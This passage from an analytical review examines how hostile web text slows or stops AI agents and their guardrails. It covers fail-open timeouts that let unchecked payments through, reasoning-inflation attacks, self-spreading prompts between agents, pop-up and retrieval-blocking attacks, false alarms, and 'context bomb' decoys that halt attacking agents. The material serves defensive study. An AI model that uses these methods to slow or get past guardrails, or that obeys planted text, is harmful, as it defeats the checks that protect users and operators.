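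The numbers of completed tasks are too small to show that either rule helps or harms. If the conditions had no effect, the probability of a difference at least as large as five tasks against three would be about 0.65 by Fisher's exact test, and 0.37 for six against three. A test that compares the results task by task would be more sensitive, because the agent attempted the same ten tasks each time. But even if the three tasks it completed in the blocking condition were among those it completed in the allowing condition, that test would give a probability of 0.25. To reliably detect a real fall in the completion rate from 50% to 30%, the researchers would have needed over 90 separate tasks in each condition.

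Zhou and colleagues think the agent completed more tasks with the allow rule than on the clean site because the hostile text made the guardrail block legitimate actions, and timeouts let the agent get around those blocks. This could explain why the agent completed six tasks with the allow rule and four when attacked without a timeout, but not why it completed only five on the clean site, which had no hostile text. The guardrail may also block legitimate actions on a clean site, but showing that would require a run without a guardrail.

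The counts of individual actions are more informative. With the block rule, 62% of the agent's actions failed because the check didn't finish. With the allow rule, ten of the 17 timeouts occurred in the checkout task, where the agent took 11 steps, entered the payment details and placed the order without a verdict on the payment. The user had asked for this order, so the test shows that a payment can go through without a completed check, but not that an attacker can redirect one. The paper also reports that in the multi-agent test, a guardrail that had used up its token budget let through malicious content it would normally have blocked. It gives no count of such cases, and another section describes this kind of bypass only as a plausible consequence.

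### What allowing and blocking cost

The better rule depends on how likely the unchecked action is to be harmful and on what each mistake costs. Let p be the probability that the action is harmful, H the cost of the harm, and B the cost of blocking a good action. Then

expected loss from allowing = p × H

expected loss from blocking = (1 − p) × B

so blocking is better when

p > B / (H + B)

Suppose an unauthorised payment would cost the user $500 and a failed purchase costs $5 in time and inconvenience. Blocking is then the better choice if more than 5/505, or about 1%, of unchecked payments would be harmful. *PolicyGuard* makes the same argument without numbers.

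For other actions the threshold is much higher. Putting the wrong filter in the basket is easy to undo, so H might be $1. If blocking still costs $5, the software should allow the action unless the probability of harm exceeds 83%. Blocking can also be expensive. If an agent has an hour left to cancel a $300 hotel booking for free, and a wrongful cancellation would cost $100, the threshold is 75%.

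When a safety check on a moving machine runs out of time, both continuing and stopping can be dangerous. Gu and colleagues cite an attack that delayed a driverless car's perception and led to crashes in about 95% of tests. With a fallback that stopped the car safely, a similar delay would have ended the trip instead of causing a crash. But *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (2026), which describes a control layer for robots that halts all actions if the layer itself fails, acknowledges that halting may cause other failures when timing is critical.

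An operator might try to estimate p from past records. In the OpenAI snapshot described earlier, the reviewer declined to approve 7 of 720 actions, or about 1%, though some of those may have been harmless. Network faults and busy servers have little to do with the agent's task, so the actions whose checks time out should normally resemble the rest.

An attacker can raise p, the share of unchecked actions that are harmful. Suppose that ordinary faults cause 100 timeouts a month, and that one of the affected actions is harmful. Someone then publishes pages that cause another 100 timeouts, and half of these pages also persuade the agent to propose a fraudulent payment. Now 51 of the 200 unchecked actions are harmful, and p has risen from 1% to over 25%. A rule based on last month's records would still use the 1% figure, so it would be wrong during the attack.

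An attacker can raise p only by both misleading the agent and slowing its guardrail. If the agent ignores the fraudulent instructions, the unchecked actions are still the ones the user asked for, and allowing them does little harm. The web-shop test involved only a slowdown, so it doesn't show how often an attack would succeed at both.

The fallback rule also affects whether an attack is worth attempting. If the system fails open, a thief can make money by slowing the guardrail. If it fails closed, the attacker can only stop the purchase, which might interest a competing shop but not a thief. Zhou and colleagues count both outcomes as a win for the attacker, but going without a coffee filter is a much smaller loss for the user than losing $500.

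### Responses between allow and block

Zhou and colleagues conclude that "the attacker wins regardless of which failure mode the defender chooses". Their experiment supports this only for rules that treat every timed-out action alike, but software can also handle different actions differently when a check times out.

The most obvious response to a timeout is to run the check again. *AGM* (2026), a memory system for robots, never treats a failed query as a verdict, but holds its position and repeats the query after a pause. Retrying works well when a network connection has failed, but it is little use against hostile text, which will still be in the guardrail's input the next time. If the web-shop software did retry each check, the main effect was that the agent waited three times as long for the same block.

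Asking a person is also an old idea. Saltzer and Schroeder's glossary includes the "prescript", a rule that allows for human judgment before access. *GuardianAgentBench* (2026) applies the idea to agents. Its guardrail returns a faulty tool call to the agent with corrective feedback. If the agent runs out of retries, the guardrail blocks the call, alerts a person and gives them the full history. But people approve most of what agents ask them. If the shop's software had asked the user after each timeout instead of blocking, it would have asked 34 questions over ten tasks.

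A faster, simpler check can also take over when the main one times out. One candidate is Anthropic's single-token filter, which on its own blocked 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of overeager ones. The table below estimates the expected loss per timed-out payment, with H at $500 and B at $5. It assumes that users stop 13.6% of bad payments, the same share of dangerous commands that Anthropic's testers stopped, that they approve every good payment, and that answering costs nothing.

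| Response | p = 0.1% | p = 1% | p = 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | $0.50 | $5.00 | $125.00 |
| Block | $5.00 | $4.95 | $3.75 |
| Ask the user | $0.43 | $4.32 | $108.00 |
| Use the single-token filter | $0.46 | $0.75 | $8.57 |

The filter costs less than blocking until p reaches about 12%. Above that, as in a determined attack, blocking is better. Both test results come from coding sessions, not purchases, and the filter would probably miss more if the page also contained text written to mislead it. The figure for the user may be too pessimistic, since a user might consider a rare question about a specific payment more carefully than one of many routine requests. Even so, an inattentive user provides hardly more protection than the allow rule.

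Fixed rules, such as a spending limit, are faster still, but they work less well for open-ended actions. *LEANGUARD* (2026), a rule-based guardrail, blocks any call whose effect it can't determine, such as a general shell command or a market order without a price. If a coding agent used it as a fallback, it would still block much of the agent's work whenever the main check timed out.

The software can also let the agent continue with reduced powers. *AuthGuard-R* (2026), a control system for robots, rejects ordinary actions when a check fails but still allows a short list of pre-approved ones, including stopping, returning to a safe position and asking a person for help. Similarly, a shopping agent in a read-only mode could keep comparing filters and leave the order to the user. The software should remove the payment tool instead of telling the model not to use it. Weng and colleagues class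 this kind of limit as the strongest because even a model misled by a page can't break it.

The expected-loss calculation suggests a rule that depends on what is at stake in each action. *The Alignment Flywheel* (2026) describes such a rule for autonomous systems in general. If a check takes too long, the system blocks a high-risk action and opens an urgent case for review. It may allow a low-risk action but must log and escalate it. In the coffee filter example, the software could let the agent open the shop's pages and fill the basket even if the check hasn't finished, then stop at the payment and ask the user.

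This removes most of the dilemma for a purchase, because the attacker can't force an unchecked payment or make the agent lose all its work. The approach depends on classifying actions correctly. If a model judges the stakes after reading the page, hostile text could mislead it or slow it down, so the classification should use fixed features such as the tool and the amount. Even an action that looks harmless, such as opening a web address, can give away private data if the agent has put that data in the address.

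These designs also do little to shorten the wait, because each check can still run for 30 seconds before the fallback applies. *The Alignment Flywheel* addresses this with a circuit breaker, which switches the system to a restricted mode after repeated timeouts so that it stops waiting for an unresponsive guardrail.

No one seems to have tested these fallbacks against text written to slow a guardrail, and results from a different setting give reason for caution. Gu and colleagues describe a test in which an attack overloaded a chain of several models. The defences, including limits on how much data could queue, either let throughput collapse or discarded 96.7% of the data. A stakes-dependent rule could also fail if most of an agent's actions are high-stakes. For example, an agent that only pays invoices would have little left to do once its checks began to time out.

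## How one page can affect many agents

A single hostile review of the coffee filter can slow many safety checks in four ways. Many shoppers' agents may open the same page. One agent may keep the review in its history, so its guardrail rereads the review before every later action. An agent may pass the text to other agents that never visited the shop. Agents that share a guardrail may have to wait while it finishes a long check for one of them.

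### Many readers of one page

*Mind the Web* (2025), a study of attacks on web-browsing agents, reports that text in comments, reviews and posts works against every type of agent, whether the agent reads the page's structure, screenshots or both. Text inside an image reaches only agents that use vision. Hidden text doesn't appear in screenshots, so an attacker who wants to reach every type of agent has to use visible text, which human visitors can notice and report.

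Suppose that 1,000 agents visit the filter's page in a month, 600 of them load the review, and half of those have a guardrail that receives page text. If the review adds 34 seconds, the average increase in the web-shop test, to one check for each of these 300 agents, the guardrails run for almost three extra hours in total. Each user waits only 34 seconds longer because the agents run separately, but a company that operates all 300 agents pays for all the extra time.

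### Repeated checks in one session

The delay does add up within one session if the guardrail receives the agent's whole history, so the same text can cause more total delay if the agent reads it early. If the agent reads the review just before the fourth of 12 checks, nine checks include it, compared with only one if the agent reads it just before the last check.

Zhou and colleagues tested this with OpenHands, a coding agent whose own model rates the risk of each action. The model was DeepSeek-V3.2. The tasks came from SWE-bench, a benchmark built from real problem reports in open-source projects such as Django and scikit-learn. The researchers put hostile text in one of three places in the project's files and measured how many more reasoning tokens the model wrote.

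| Location of the text | Average ratio | Highest ratio | Tasks above 3× |
|---|---|---|---|
| README file | 25.9× | 36.3× | 3 of 3 |
| Configuration file | 11.9× | 20.7× | 2 of 3 |
| Comment in the code | 5.5× | 13.2× | 1 of 3 |

The researchers attribute the README's large effect to timing, since the agent reads the file early and its text remains present for every later rating. A comment on a function can affect the agent only once it examines that function. A code comment also has less room for text, so timing may not be the whole explanation. Adding identical text to the history at different steps would show how much timing contributes.

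The number of tasks is unclear. The paper's text and chart caption both give 20, but its table counts tasks out of three. Those fractions can't be simplified from counts out of 20, because 20 is not divisible by three. The averages also fit three tasks. For the code comment, an average of 5.5× and a maximum of 13.2× would leave the other two tasks averaging about 1.7×, which is consistent with the table's count of one task in three exceeding 3×. The researchers may have run 20 tasks and tabulated only three, but until they clarify this, it is safer to treat the averages as results from three.

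The paper also reports that the README text raised the checking time for one task from about 138 seconds to over 59 minutes. These figures appear to be calculated rather than measured. A normal action took 9.2 seconds, so 15 actions take 138 seconds, and multiplying that by 25.9 gives 59.6 minutes. This assumes all of the 9.2 seconds grows in proportion to the number of reasoning tokens. The model normally wrote only about 84 reasoning tokens per action, or nine per second, so it probably spent much of the time on other work, such as processing the input and writing the action.

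At 100 tokens a second, the extra reasoning would add 21 seconds per action, and the 15 actions would take about seven and a half minutes. The 59-minute figure is realistic only if the model writes nine tokens a second. The paper's introduction also treats an increase in tokens as an increase in latency. It lists the 36.3× peak as latency, but the results section gives it as tokens.

Hostile text in the README or the configuration file also led the model to rate some harmless actions as medium-risk or high-risk. On the clean projects, it rated no action as high-risk. A developer whose software blocks actions with these ratings would lose work as well as time.

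A hostile file stays in a project after the agent's session ends, until somebody removes it, and can affect every developer whose agent reads it. To add one to someone else's project, an attacker needs a maintainer to accept the change, whereas a review on a shopping site can usually be posted without such approval.

### Text passed between agents

An agent can carry hostile text to places the text's author couldn't reach. Suppose the shopping agent compares coffee filters in an office's shared notes and quotes the review. A colleague's agent that later opens the notes reads the quotation without visiting the shop. *SOK* (2026), an overview of attacks through agents' data and tools, calls this cycle a viral agent loop, in which one agent reads the text and changes its surroundings, and another agent later retrieves the change as input. The loop requires no software bug, because both agents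 use only the permissions they already have.

When several agents divide up a task, they pass text to one another by design. Zhou and colleagues built three such systems with LangGraph, a framework for connecting agents. The agents ran on GPT-4o-mini. A guardrail, built with the NeMo Guardrails toolkit and the model Qwen3.5-Flash, checked the messages between them. The agents worked on 25 tasks in healthcare, law, finance, software development and intelligence gathering from public sources.

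In one arrangement, an agent collects material and gives it to three specialist agents, each with its own guardrail check. A hostile document then causes three long checks. If they run in parallel, the user waits only for the slowest one, but the operator pays for all three. In a chain of four agents with a check between each stage, the delays add up. Judging by the largest slowdown and how long that check took, a normal check took about five seconds. At an eightfold slowdown, the chain's three checks would take two minutes instead of 15 seconds. If the guardrail blocks the text, the chain stops before completing the task.

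The slowdown depended on where the text entered the system.

| Entry point | Average tokens | Highest tokens | Average delay | Highest delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Result returned by a tool | 9.7× | 115.8× | 10.3× | 106.0× |
| Message from another agent | 7.2× | 115.2× | 8.0× | 148.2× |
| Shared memory | 4.3× | 40.3× | 3.3× | 27.8× |
| User's instruction | 1.6× | 4.1× | 1.6× | 3.4× |

The average delays range from 1.6× to 10.3×, far below the 148× peak, and a few extreme checks may have raised even those averages considerably. If the researchers ran each of the 25 tasks once per entry point and averaged the ratios, the single 148.2× result accounts for almost three quarters of the total for agents' messages, and the other 24 tasks average only about 2.2×. For tool results, removing the highest value would lower the average from 10.3× to 6.3×. An operator of such a system should expect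 moderate delays on most tasks and an occasional check that takes many minutes.

Agents often summarise or reformat text before passing it on. In these tests, that weakened the hostile text, but it still lengthened later checks. Rewriting could also make the checks longer still. In one case, the guardrail's analysis grew from 135 to 20,425 characters after an agent reformatted a document. So an operator can't rely on a summarising agent to make a hostile page harmless to the agents after it.

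Other researchers have studied text designed to spread. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) summarises tests of Morris-II, a text that email assistants copy into the messages they write. The tests used 2,000 emails from 20 employees of the energy company Enron. Over a chain of 20 assistants, the rate at which the assistants both copied the text and carried out its author's aim stayed near 100% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and fell to 64% with Gemini 1.5 Pro.

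If 64% is the share of attempts that got through all 20 steps, each step succeeded about 98% of the time. If each model passed the text on 80% of the time, only about 1% of attempts would get through the same chain. A modest improvement in each agent's resistance can therefore stop text from travelling far, although it does little to protect the first few agents. Text can still reach many agents through short chains if each agent writes to many others. In one set-up, about one generated message in five compromised a new assistant, so an affected assistant that wrote to ten unaffected ones would compromise two on average.

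Newer models seem to resist deliberate spreading better. *Mind Viruses* (2026), a study of self-spreading ideas among agents, found that a warning in the agents' instructions gave at least some general protection. Stronger Claude models behaved as if they had this warning even when they did not. Text without clear instructions to spread tended to die out, but the study could not rule out a more sophisticated text that gets around the warning. This protection may not carry over to the LangGraph systems, where forwarding documents is part of the agents' job, so they have less reason to refuse than when they get an unusual request to copy something.

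*CORBA* (2025) describes text that keeps an agent busy with useless work and also spreads to the agents connected to it. The attack's formal goal is to block every agent reachable from the first one after a finite number of steps. The connections between agents determine which ones are reachable. In a one-way chain of five agents, text that enters at the third can reach only the fourth and fifth, but if all five can message one another, it can reach the other four in one step. *From Thinker to Society* (2026), a survey of agent security, describes the attack as independent of the pattern of connections, which may be true of its mechanism but not of which agents it can reach.

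Gu and colleagues report another case, Mobius Injection, in which one text made agents keep triggering more work. The number of calls rose by up to 51× at a single agent, and the 95th-percentile delay across several agents rose by up to 229×. These are the highest values in the study, so they have the same limitation as the 148× peak. CORBA and Mobius Injection both disrupt the agents' own work. They show that a disruption can spread between agents, but not how long a guardrail would take to check the messages that carry it.

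### One long check in a shared queue

Hostile text can delay agents that never receive it. If agents share a guardrail that handles one request at a time, a long check delays every request behind it. Network engineers call this head-of-line blocking.

In their third LangGraph setup, Zhou and colleagues put four agents under a supervisor. The agents shared one guardrail, which they could use only one at a time. When hostile text reached one agent, the whole system's throughput fell by 23.3%, so the same amount of work took about 30% longer. The other three agents waited between 113 and 146 seconds.

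The paper describes the check that caused these waits inconsistently. One section reports more than 12 minutes of guardrail time, which matches the longest single check (730.8 seconds), while another refers to a truncated check. An agent that joined the queue at the start of a 730.8-second check would have waited the full 730.8 seconds, but the reported waits were about two minutes. The software may have cut the check short, the other agents may have joined near its end, or the 12 minutes may be the total of several shorter checks. The experiment clearly shows that one agent's page can delay the others, but the size of the delay is hard to apply to another system without knowing which explanation is right.

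### Why rare long checks matter so much

A standard formula from queueing theory shows how such waits arise. It describes a single server that handles requests in order of arrival, when the requests arrive at random and independently of one another. The mean time a request spends waiting before its own check begins is

W = λE[S²] / (2(1 − ρ)), with ρ = λE[S]

Here λ is the average number of checks that arrive per second, S is the time a check takes, and E denotes an average. The utilisation ρ is the share of time the guardrail is busy. The formula includes E[S²], the average squared checking time, so one check of 100 seconds adds as much to this term as 10,000 checks of one second.

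The following illustrative figures combine the average times from the web shop with the longest check from the LangGraph test, although the two tests used different guardrails. In each case, 0.3 checks arrive per second, or one every 3.3 seconds.

| Checking times | Guardrail busy (ρ) | Mean wait |
|---|---|---|
| All checks take 1.28 seconds | 38% | 0.4 seconds |
| 1% take 35.28 seconds, the rest 1.28 | 49% | 4.1 seconds |
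| 1 in 1,000 takes 730.8 seconds, the rest 1.28 | 60% | about 202 seconds |

For the middle row, the average checking time is 0.99 × 1.28 + 0.01 × 35.28 = 1.62 seconds, which gives ρ = 0.3 × 1.62 = 0.486. The average squared time is 0.99 × 1.28² + 0.01 × 35.28² = 14.07, so the mean wait is 0.3 × 14.07 / (2 × 0.514) = 4.1 seconds. The last row has one-tenth as many long checks, but its mean wait is almost 50 times as long.

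Few users would wait 202 seconds. If one check in 1,000 is long, a long check arrives about every 56 minutes on average. During the 12 minutes it runs, about 219 other checks arrive, and the guardrail then needs about seven and a half more minutes to clear the backlog if no other long check arrives. Most requests outside these periods wait very little, so an operator who looked only at typical waiting times could miss the problem. Users caught in a long wait would think the service had failed.

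If long checks become common enough for ρ to reach 1, checks arrive as fast as the guardrail can complete them and the backlog keeps growing. In this example, that happens when about 6% of checks take 35.28 seconds, or when about one in 355 takes 730.8 seconds. Stopping the long checks in the last row after 30 seconds would cut the mean wait from 202 seconds to 0.6. The agent that read the hostile page would still lack a verdict, but the other agents would hardly be delayed.

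The formula also exaggerates the waits in a small system. It assumes that new checks keep arriving however long the queue is, but an agent waiting for a verdict usually doesn't propose another action. With four agents, at most three requests can wait behind the one in progress. The assumption is more realistic for a guardrail that serves thousands of independent users, because delaying some of them doesn't stop others from starting tasks. The waits could also be longer than the formula predicts, because hostile checks may arrive in clusters. An agent that keeps the text in its history sends one long check after another.

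### Guardrails that run many checks at once

Large services rarely process requests one at a time and commonly use continuous batching, in which a server handles many requests at once and fills each slot with a waiting request as soon as it is free. A long check then occupies one slot while short checks pass through the others. In the worst row of the table, the checks would occupy an average of only 0.6 slots, so a server with 16 slots would almost always have one free.

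In *Rethinking Latency Denial-of-Service*, Wang, Fan and colleagues (2026) tested how well this protects other users. They ran Qwen3-8B on one graphics processor with 16 places and sent it a mix of normal requests and hostile ones that produced very long outputs. Even when 50% to 75% of the requests were hostile, normal users waited only about 3% to 5.7% longer for the first token of their answer.

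The researchers also derived an upper limit on the extra wait for that first token. The limit is the time the server needs to process the hostile request's input, divided by the number of places. If processing the input takes 0.8 seconds and there are 16 places, the average extra wait is at most 0.05 seconds. The limit doesn't depend on the length of the hostile output. It holds only while the server has enough memory and its utilisation stays below 1 − 1/B, where B is the number of places, or about 94% for 16 places.

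A guardrail's verdict usually comes at the end of its output, so the speed of the remaining tokens matters too. In the same test, each one took about 5 milliseconds (roughly 7%) longer, which would add 1.5 seconds to a 300-token analysis. This delay is noticeable over a dozen checks but far shorter than the waits of around two minutes in the LangGraph test. However, parallel serving does not help an agent whose own check is long.

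The protection weakens when memory runs short. The server stores intermediate results for every token of every request in progress. A check that reads 10,000 tokens and writes 82,000, the length of the longest output in the LangGraph test, would end up using about nine times as much memory as one that reads the same input and writes 300. When the memory is full, the server has to delay new requests or interrupt running ones, and head-of-line blocking returns. Wang and colleagues attacked a server's memory directly and made users wait 75 to 742 times as long as normal for their first token. Their attacker was a customer who could send many requests and react to the server's load. Someone who posts a product review can do neither, though a popular page might cause enough agents to send checks to a small server at once to have a similar effect.

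Small increases in work can also slow a server that is already nearly full. Gu and colleagues describe GateDrain, an attack that makes devices send more of their images to a shared cloud model. Demand on the cloud model rose only 2.16-fold, but delays for the slowest 1% of ordinary requests grew 2.26-fold to 12.8-fold, depending on how requests arrived. A guardrail's queue behaves in the same way, although GateDrain targeted image recognition rather than a safety check. The effect of one page on other users therefore depends on how much spare capacity the guardrail has, how many checks it can run at once, and whether different customers have separate queues.

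### Does one page affect every agent that reads it?

Zhou and colleagues write that a single page can attack all web agents that visit it at the same time, whatever model their guardrails use. The first half is reasonable as a statement about exposure, because every visiting agent may receive the same text.

The effect on those agents varies much more. In the web-shop test, one text slowed three guardrail models by factors from 2.83 to 27.6. At the lower factor, a check that normally takes one second would take less than three, and the user may not notice. All three models had the same guardrail instructions and received the same description of the page. Real products differ more, since some guardrails never see page text and others answer with a single token.

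The effect also depends on the task. In the LangGraph systems, hostile text increased the guardrail's output by 12.3× on average in healthcare tasks but only 1.3× in legal ones, where the highest ratio was 2.8×. The healthcare average includes one result of 115.2×, so the typical difference is smaller than these averages suggest. Still, no legal task slowed down nearly as much as the paper's abstract reports, even though the legal tasks used the same guardrail model.

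This variety protects agents as a whole, but not the users of one product. If thousands of people use a coding agent with the same default guardrail, instructions and time limit, text that slows one person's checks will probably slow many other people's too. A page is therefore more likely to disrupt one popular product badly than to disrupt all agents equally. The published tests can't show whether any current product has this weakness.

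## How hostile pages make agents fail or stop without slowing them

An attacker can stop the coffee-filter purchase without delaying it. A hostile page can make the agent click in the wrong place or refuse to continue, or make its guardrail mistake the payment for fraud and block it. Any of these can happen within a second or two, so time limits don't help, and an operator who monitors only response times sees nothing unusual. Measures that count completed tasks, such as utility under attack, do show the damage.

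### Pop-ups and false leads

*Attacking Vision-Language Computer Agents via Pop-ups* (Zhang, Yu and Yang, 2024) found that agents of the time clicked pop-ups that most people would close without reading. The researchers added pop-ups to two collections of test tasks, OSWorld for desktop software and VisualWebArena for websites. On average, the agents clicked the pop-ups 86% of the time, and their task success rate fell by 47%. If that is a relative fall, an agent that normally completes 20 tasks out of 100 would complete about 11. Telling the agents to ignore pop-ups didn't help, and neither did labelling the pop-ups as advertisements.

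An agent that clicks doesn't always fail its task. It may close whatever it opened and carry on, having wasted a step or two, or it may treat the new page as part of the task and never return to the filter. Success rates therefore measure the harm better than the number of clicks does.

Those agents are now two years old, and their successors may handle pop-ups much better. Tracebit's *Making attacking agents pay* (2026) shows that false information can still divert some current models, although the test took place in a cloud account instead of on web pages. Tracebit is a security company that plants decoys, such as fake passwords, in its customers' accounts to reveal intruders. In the test, seven models played the intruder in an Amazon Web Services (AWS) account with real weaknesses, for up to two hours per run.

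One of the nine techniques in the test was a false security report that described genuine targets as decoys. Four of the models (GPT-5.6 Cyber, Kimi, Qwen and DeepSeek) reached at least one objective in 39 of 40 runs without the report and in 2 of 40 with it. Some of the agents accepted the warning and stopped early, leaving targets they could have exploited. A shopping agent has a similar problem if a page falsely describes the right filter as discontinued, because it has to decide what is worth pursuing from text it may be unable to verify.

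GPT-6 Astra was harder to mislead than the other models. When Tracebit used all nine techniques together, Astra still reached an objective in 8 of 10 runs. Claude Opus did so in 3 of 10 and GLM in 2 of 10, while the other four models never succeeded in 40 runs. Ten runs are too few to rank Opus and GLM, but the gap between Astra and the rest is large. Tracebit reports that more capable models are harder to deceive, but Astra was not an unusually strong attacker in this test, completing 2.4 objectives per run without the techniques, slightly below the average of 2.48 for all seven models.

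### Answers that never come

Instead of browsing, an agent may search a collection of manuals and reviews to find which filter fits the machine. Systems that answer questions from such collections often use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software selects the few documents most similar to the question and a language model answers from them. *Machine Against the RAG* (2024) studies "blocker" documents, which keep the system from answering. A question counts as jammed if the system answers it before the blocker enters the collection but not afterwards.

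A blocker works only if the software selects it for a question and the model then withholds its answer. If the software selects a blocker for 90% of questions about coffee filters, and the model withholds its answer to 70% of those, the blocker prevents answers to 63% of the questions. It has no effect on questions about train times, because the software never selects it for them. A single blocker is therefore more of a threat to one topic than to the whole collection.

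Results also depend on which questions the researchers count. Suppose a system normally answers 80 of 100 questions but only 20 with the blocker present. The blocker has jammed 60% of all the questions, or 75% of those the system normally answers.

Jamming is hard to notice because it looks like something developers want a model to do, which is to admit when its sources contain no answer. A user who reads that the system doesn't know which filter fits will probably conclude that the manual is missing, even though the system still has the documents it answered from before, except any that the blocker pushed out of the selection. An agent in the same position may guess, ask the user or give up.

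A model can also refuse because something on the page makes it treat the task as forbidden. Such a refusal takes very little time, because it can be a single sentence. Two of the texts that Sewani found on live sites were written for a similar purpose.

Malware authors use the same effect against security software. The Indian Express' *What is context bombing* reports that the security company Socket found injected text designed to shut down AI-assisted malware analysis before it could reach a verdict. The newspaper calls a prototype found by another company, Check Point, similar. However, Tracebit's *Context Bombs* (2026) says the Check Point malware contained text insisting that the program was harmless, which is an attempt to obtain a wrong verdict.

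A refusal of this kind has the same result for a guardrail as a timeout, but it arrives almost immediately. Under a fail-open rule, the payment would go ahead unchecked.

### False alarms

The guardrail can also return a clear verdict that is wrong. Researchers studying attacks on guardrails have mostly looked at harmful content that gets through. Zhang, Xiong and Mao pointed out in *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword* (2024) that an attacker can exploit the opposite error by making a guardrail reject harmless requests. The user then loses the service even though the model and the network are working normally.

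Their attacker needed more access than someone who posts a review has. In one version, the attacker inserted text into the template that a user's software adds to every request, and in the other, they corrupted the model through its training data. Inserting text has since become easier with agents, because many guardrails now routinely read text from web pages. In the OpenHands test by Zhou and colleagues, false alarms were a side effect of text written to prolong the model's reasoning, so text written to cause false alarms might produce more of them.

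Even a modest rate of false alarms can stop a long task. If a guardrail wrongly blocks each harmless action with probability q, and one block ends the task, then the chance of losing a task with n checks is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

Anthropic's two-stage guardrail blocked 0.4% of harmless actions in the company's test. At that rate, a purchase with 12 checks has a 4.7% chance of failing. If the agent reads a hostile review just before the fourth check, and the review raises that rate to 20% for the remaining nine checks, the chance of failure rises to about 87%. These figures assume that the checks are independent and that the agent can't find another way to continue after a block. An agent that responds to a block by trying another shop would fail less often.

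How easily an attacker can cause false alarms depends on what the guardrail checks. A clumsy attack that would never fool the agent can still set off a guardrail that searches pages for suspicious text, and so can an ordinary article about prompt injection. PIGuard, the detector mentioned earlier, works this way, and it kept an agent from completing many of its tasks even when there was no attack. A guardrail that checks only whether the payment matches the user's request is less likely to react to a suspicious review, but it also ignores a useful sign that the page is dangerous.

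### Site owners who want agents to stop

A university may want to stop agents from collecting its staff's contact details, or a company may want to stop them from breaking into its servers. Site owners don't control visitors' agents, but they can try to stop them through the text on their pages. *AI Kill Switch for Malicious Web-based LLM Agents* (Lee and Park, 2026) presents AutoGuard, a method for producing text that makes a hostile agent identify its task as harmful and stop. The text is in the page's code, where human visitors don't see it.

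The researchers tested AutoGuard on three websites they had built, with agents running on six models. They asked the agents to collect personal data from a university site, write divisive comments about news articles, or look for security weaknesses. They worded each request to get around the model's safety training, so the agents rarely refused on a clean site.

| Text on the page | Agent achieved the harmful goal | Agent explicitly refused |
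|---|---|---|
| None | 78% | 13.2% |
| Simple instruction to refuse | 73.2% | 20.9% |
| Legal or regulatory warning | 71.1% | 22.3% |
| AutoGuard | 9.1% | 80.9% |

The two columns don't add up to 100% because an agent can fail without refusing. When GPT-5.1 looked for security weaknesses, it refused only 37% of the time under AutoGuard, but its success rate still fell from 46% to zero. It discussed the subject in general terms instead of carrying out the attack. Counting only refusals would miss most of this effect.

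The result also holds to some extent outside the artificial sites. Lee and Park inserted the text into an agent's copy of six real pages, including those of Stanford's computer science department and CNN, and GPT-4o refused at least 97% of the time. They then made the text visible and tested Browser Use, a commercial agent framework that also looks at the page. The success rate fell from 94% to zero for data collection but only from 88% to 48% for comment writing, perhaps because a model can write a divisive comment without much information from the page.

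In *Prompt Injections for Defense*, the security writer Schneier (2026) points out that text which provokes a refusal works only on agents with guardrails, by which he means a model's own trained limits. He expects more attackers to run models without them. But some text can stop an agent without provoking a refusal. When Lee and Park tested AutoGuard on a version of Llama 3.3 with its refusals removed, the model's success rate fell to zero in two of the three tasks and from 86% to 23% in the third. The researchers conclude that the model was following the text as an instruction, which it can do without safety training.

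Tracebit reports a similar finding in *Context Bombs Against Abliterated AI Models*, where "abliterated" means modified to remove refusals. One new text stopped both Qwen3.8-27B and its abliterated counterpart. In 82 attack runs, the abliterated versions gained administrator access less often than the original, 2.3% of the time compared with 20.5%. Removing refusals may therefore make a model less useful to an attacker, though the test covers variants of only one model.

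Page text doesn't always influence a hostile agent. The security company NebuSec tried direct prompt injection on an automated attack tool eight times and failed every time, according to @IT's *ARTEXを3分で陥落 AIハッカーを返り討ちにする“ハッカーほいほい”が有能過ぎた*. NebuSec wanted to control the tool, which is harder than stopping it. Eight failures are also weak evidence, because a method that works a quarter of the time would fail eight times in a row about one time in ten.

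### Context bombs

The idea of trapping hostile agents is older than AutoGuard. *Cloak, Honey, Trap*, by Ayzenshteyn, Weiss and Mirsky, describes decoys and traps that exploit weaknesses of language models, such as their limited memory, to detect or disable agents that break into networks. Tracebit named one type of trap a "context bomb", which it defined in July as a short text inside a decoy that triggers an attacking model's refusal. The decoy also alerts the account's owner when the agent reads it.

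Tracebit ran 152 attacks with five models in an AWS account containing about 300 resources, such as storage, databases and servers. With one context bomb in the account, the share of runs in which the agent gained full administrator access fell from 57% to 5%. For Claude Opus 4.8, it fell from 93% to zero. Kimi K2.6 was affected least, but the share of its runs that completed at least one line of attack still fell from 80% to 22%.

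The comparison is flawed because the clean account contained no decoy, so some of the effect could come from the decoy's presence rather than its text. *Context bombs* (Cox, 2026), a post on Tracebit's website, mentions earlier tests in which warning agents about possible deception made them less likely to cause the worst damage. Still, one more password among the account's other secrets is unlikely to explain a fall from 93% to zero.

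The length of the agent's history also seems to matter. Texts that caused a refusal on their own mostly failed when the agent had already accumulated tens of thousands of tokens, and Tracebit kept only those that still worked. An agent that reads such text early in its task may therefore be easier to stop. Once the text has caused a refusal, it stays in the agent's history, so the effect tends to last. Tracebit's chief executive, quoted by The Indian Express, expects such agents to "keep refusing".

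In October, Tracebit began using the name "context bomb" for other kinds of deception too, including false leads and tasks that waste an agent's time. The table shows its main results from runs with and without all nine techniques. Both sets of runs included ordinary decoys, so this comparison is better controlled than the one in July.

| Measure | Without the techniques | With all nine |
|---|---|---|
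| Objectives completed per run, seven models | 2.48 | 0.23 |
| Runs that reached at least one objective | 70 of 71 | 13 of 70 |
| Model cost per completed objective, six models | $1.33 | $31.10 |

Townsend (2026), in *‘Context Bombs’ Cut AI Attack Success by Misleading Agents With Fake Targets*, reports that attack success fell by up to 91% and the cost of a successful attack rose 23-fold. "Up to" is misleading because the 91% is the fall in the average number of objectives achieved per run across all seven models. The share of runs with any success fell from 99% to 19%, a relative fall of 81%.

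The cost per completed objective rose 23-fold, mostly because the agents completed only about one-eleventh as many objectives per run. The average cost of a run only about doubled, with increases for individual models ranging from 1.6-fold to 3.9-fold. Tracebit excluded refusals and blocks by model providers from the October test, so these results measure deception and wasted work. They shouldn't be combined with the July results, which mainly measure refusal.

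The October techniques also slowed the agents considerably. Astra worked for 81 minutes instead of 9, and its average cost rose from $5.55 to $21.77. The false report, used alone, is a clearer example of making an agent fail without a long delay, because some runs ended early. Tracebit sells decoys and is adding these techniques to its product, so independent testing would be valuable.

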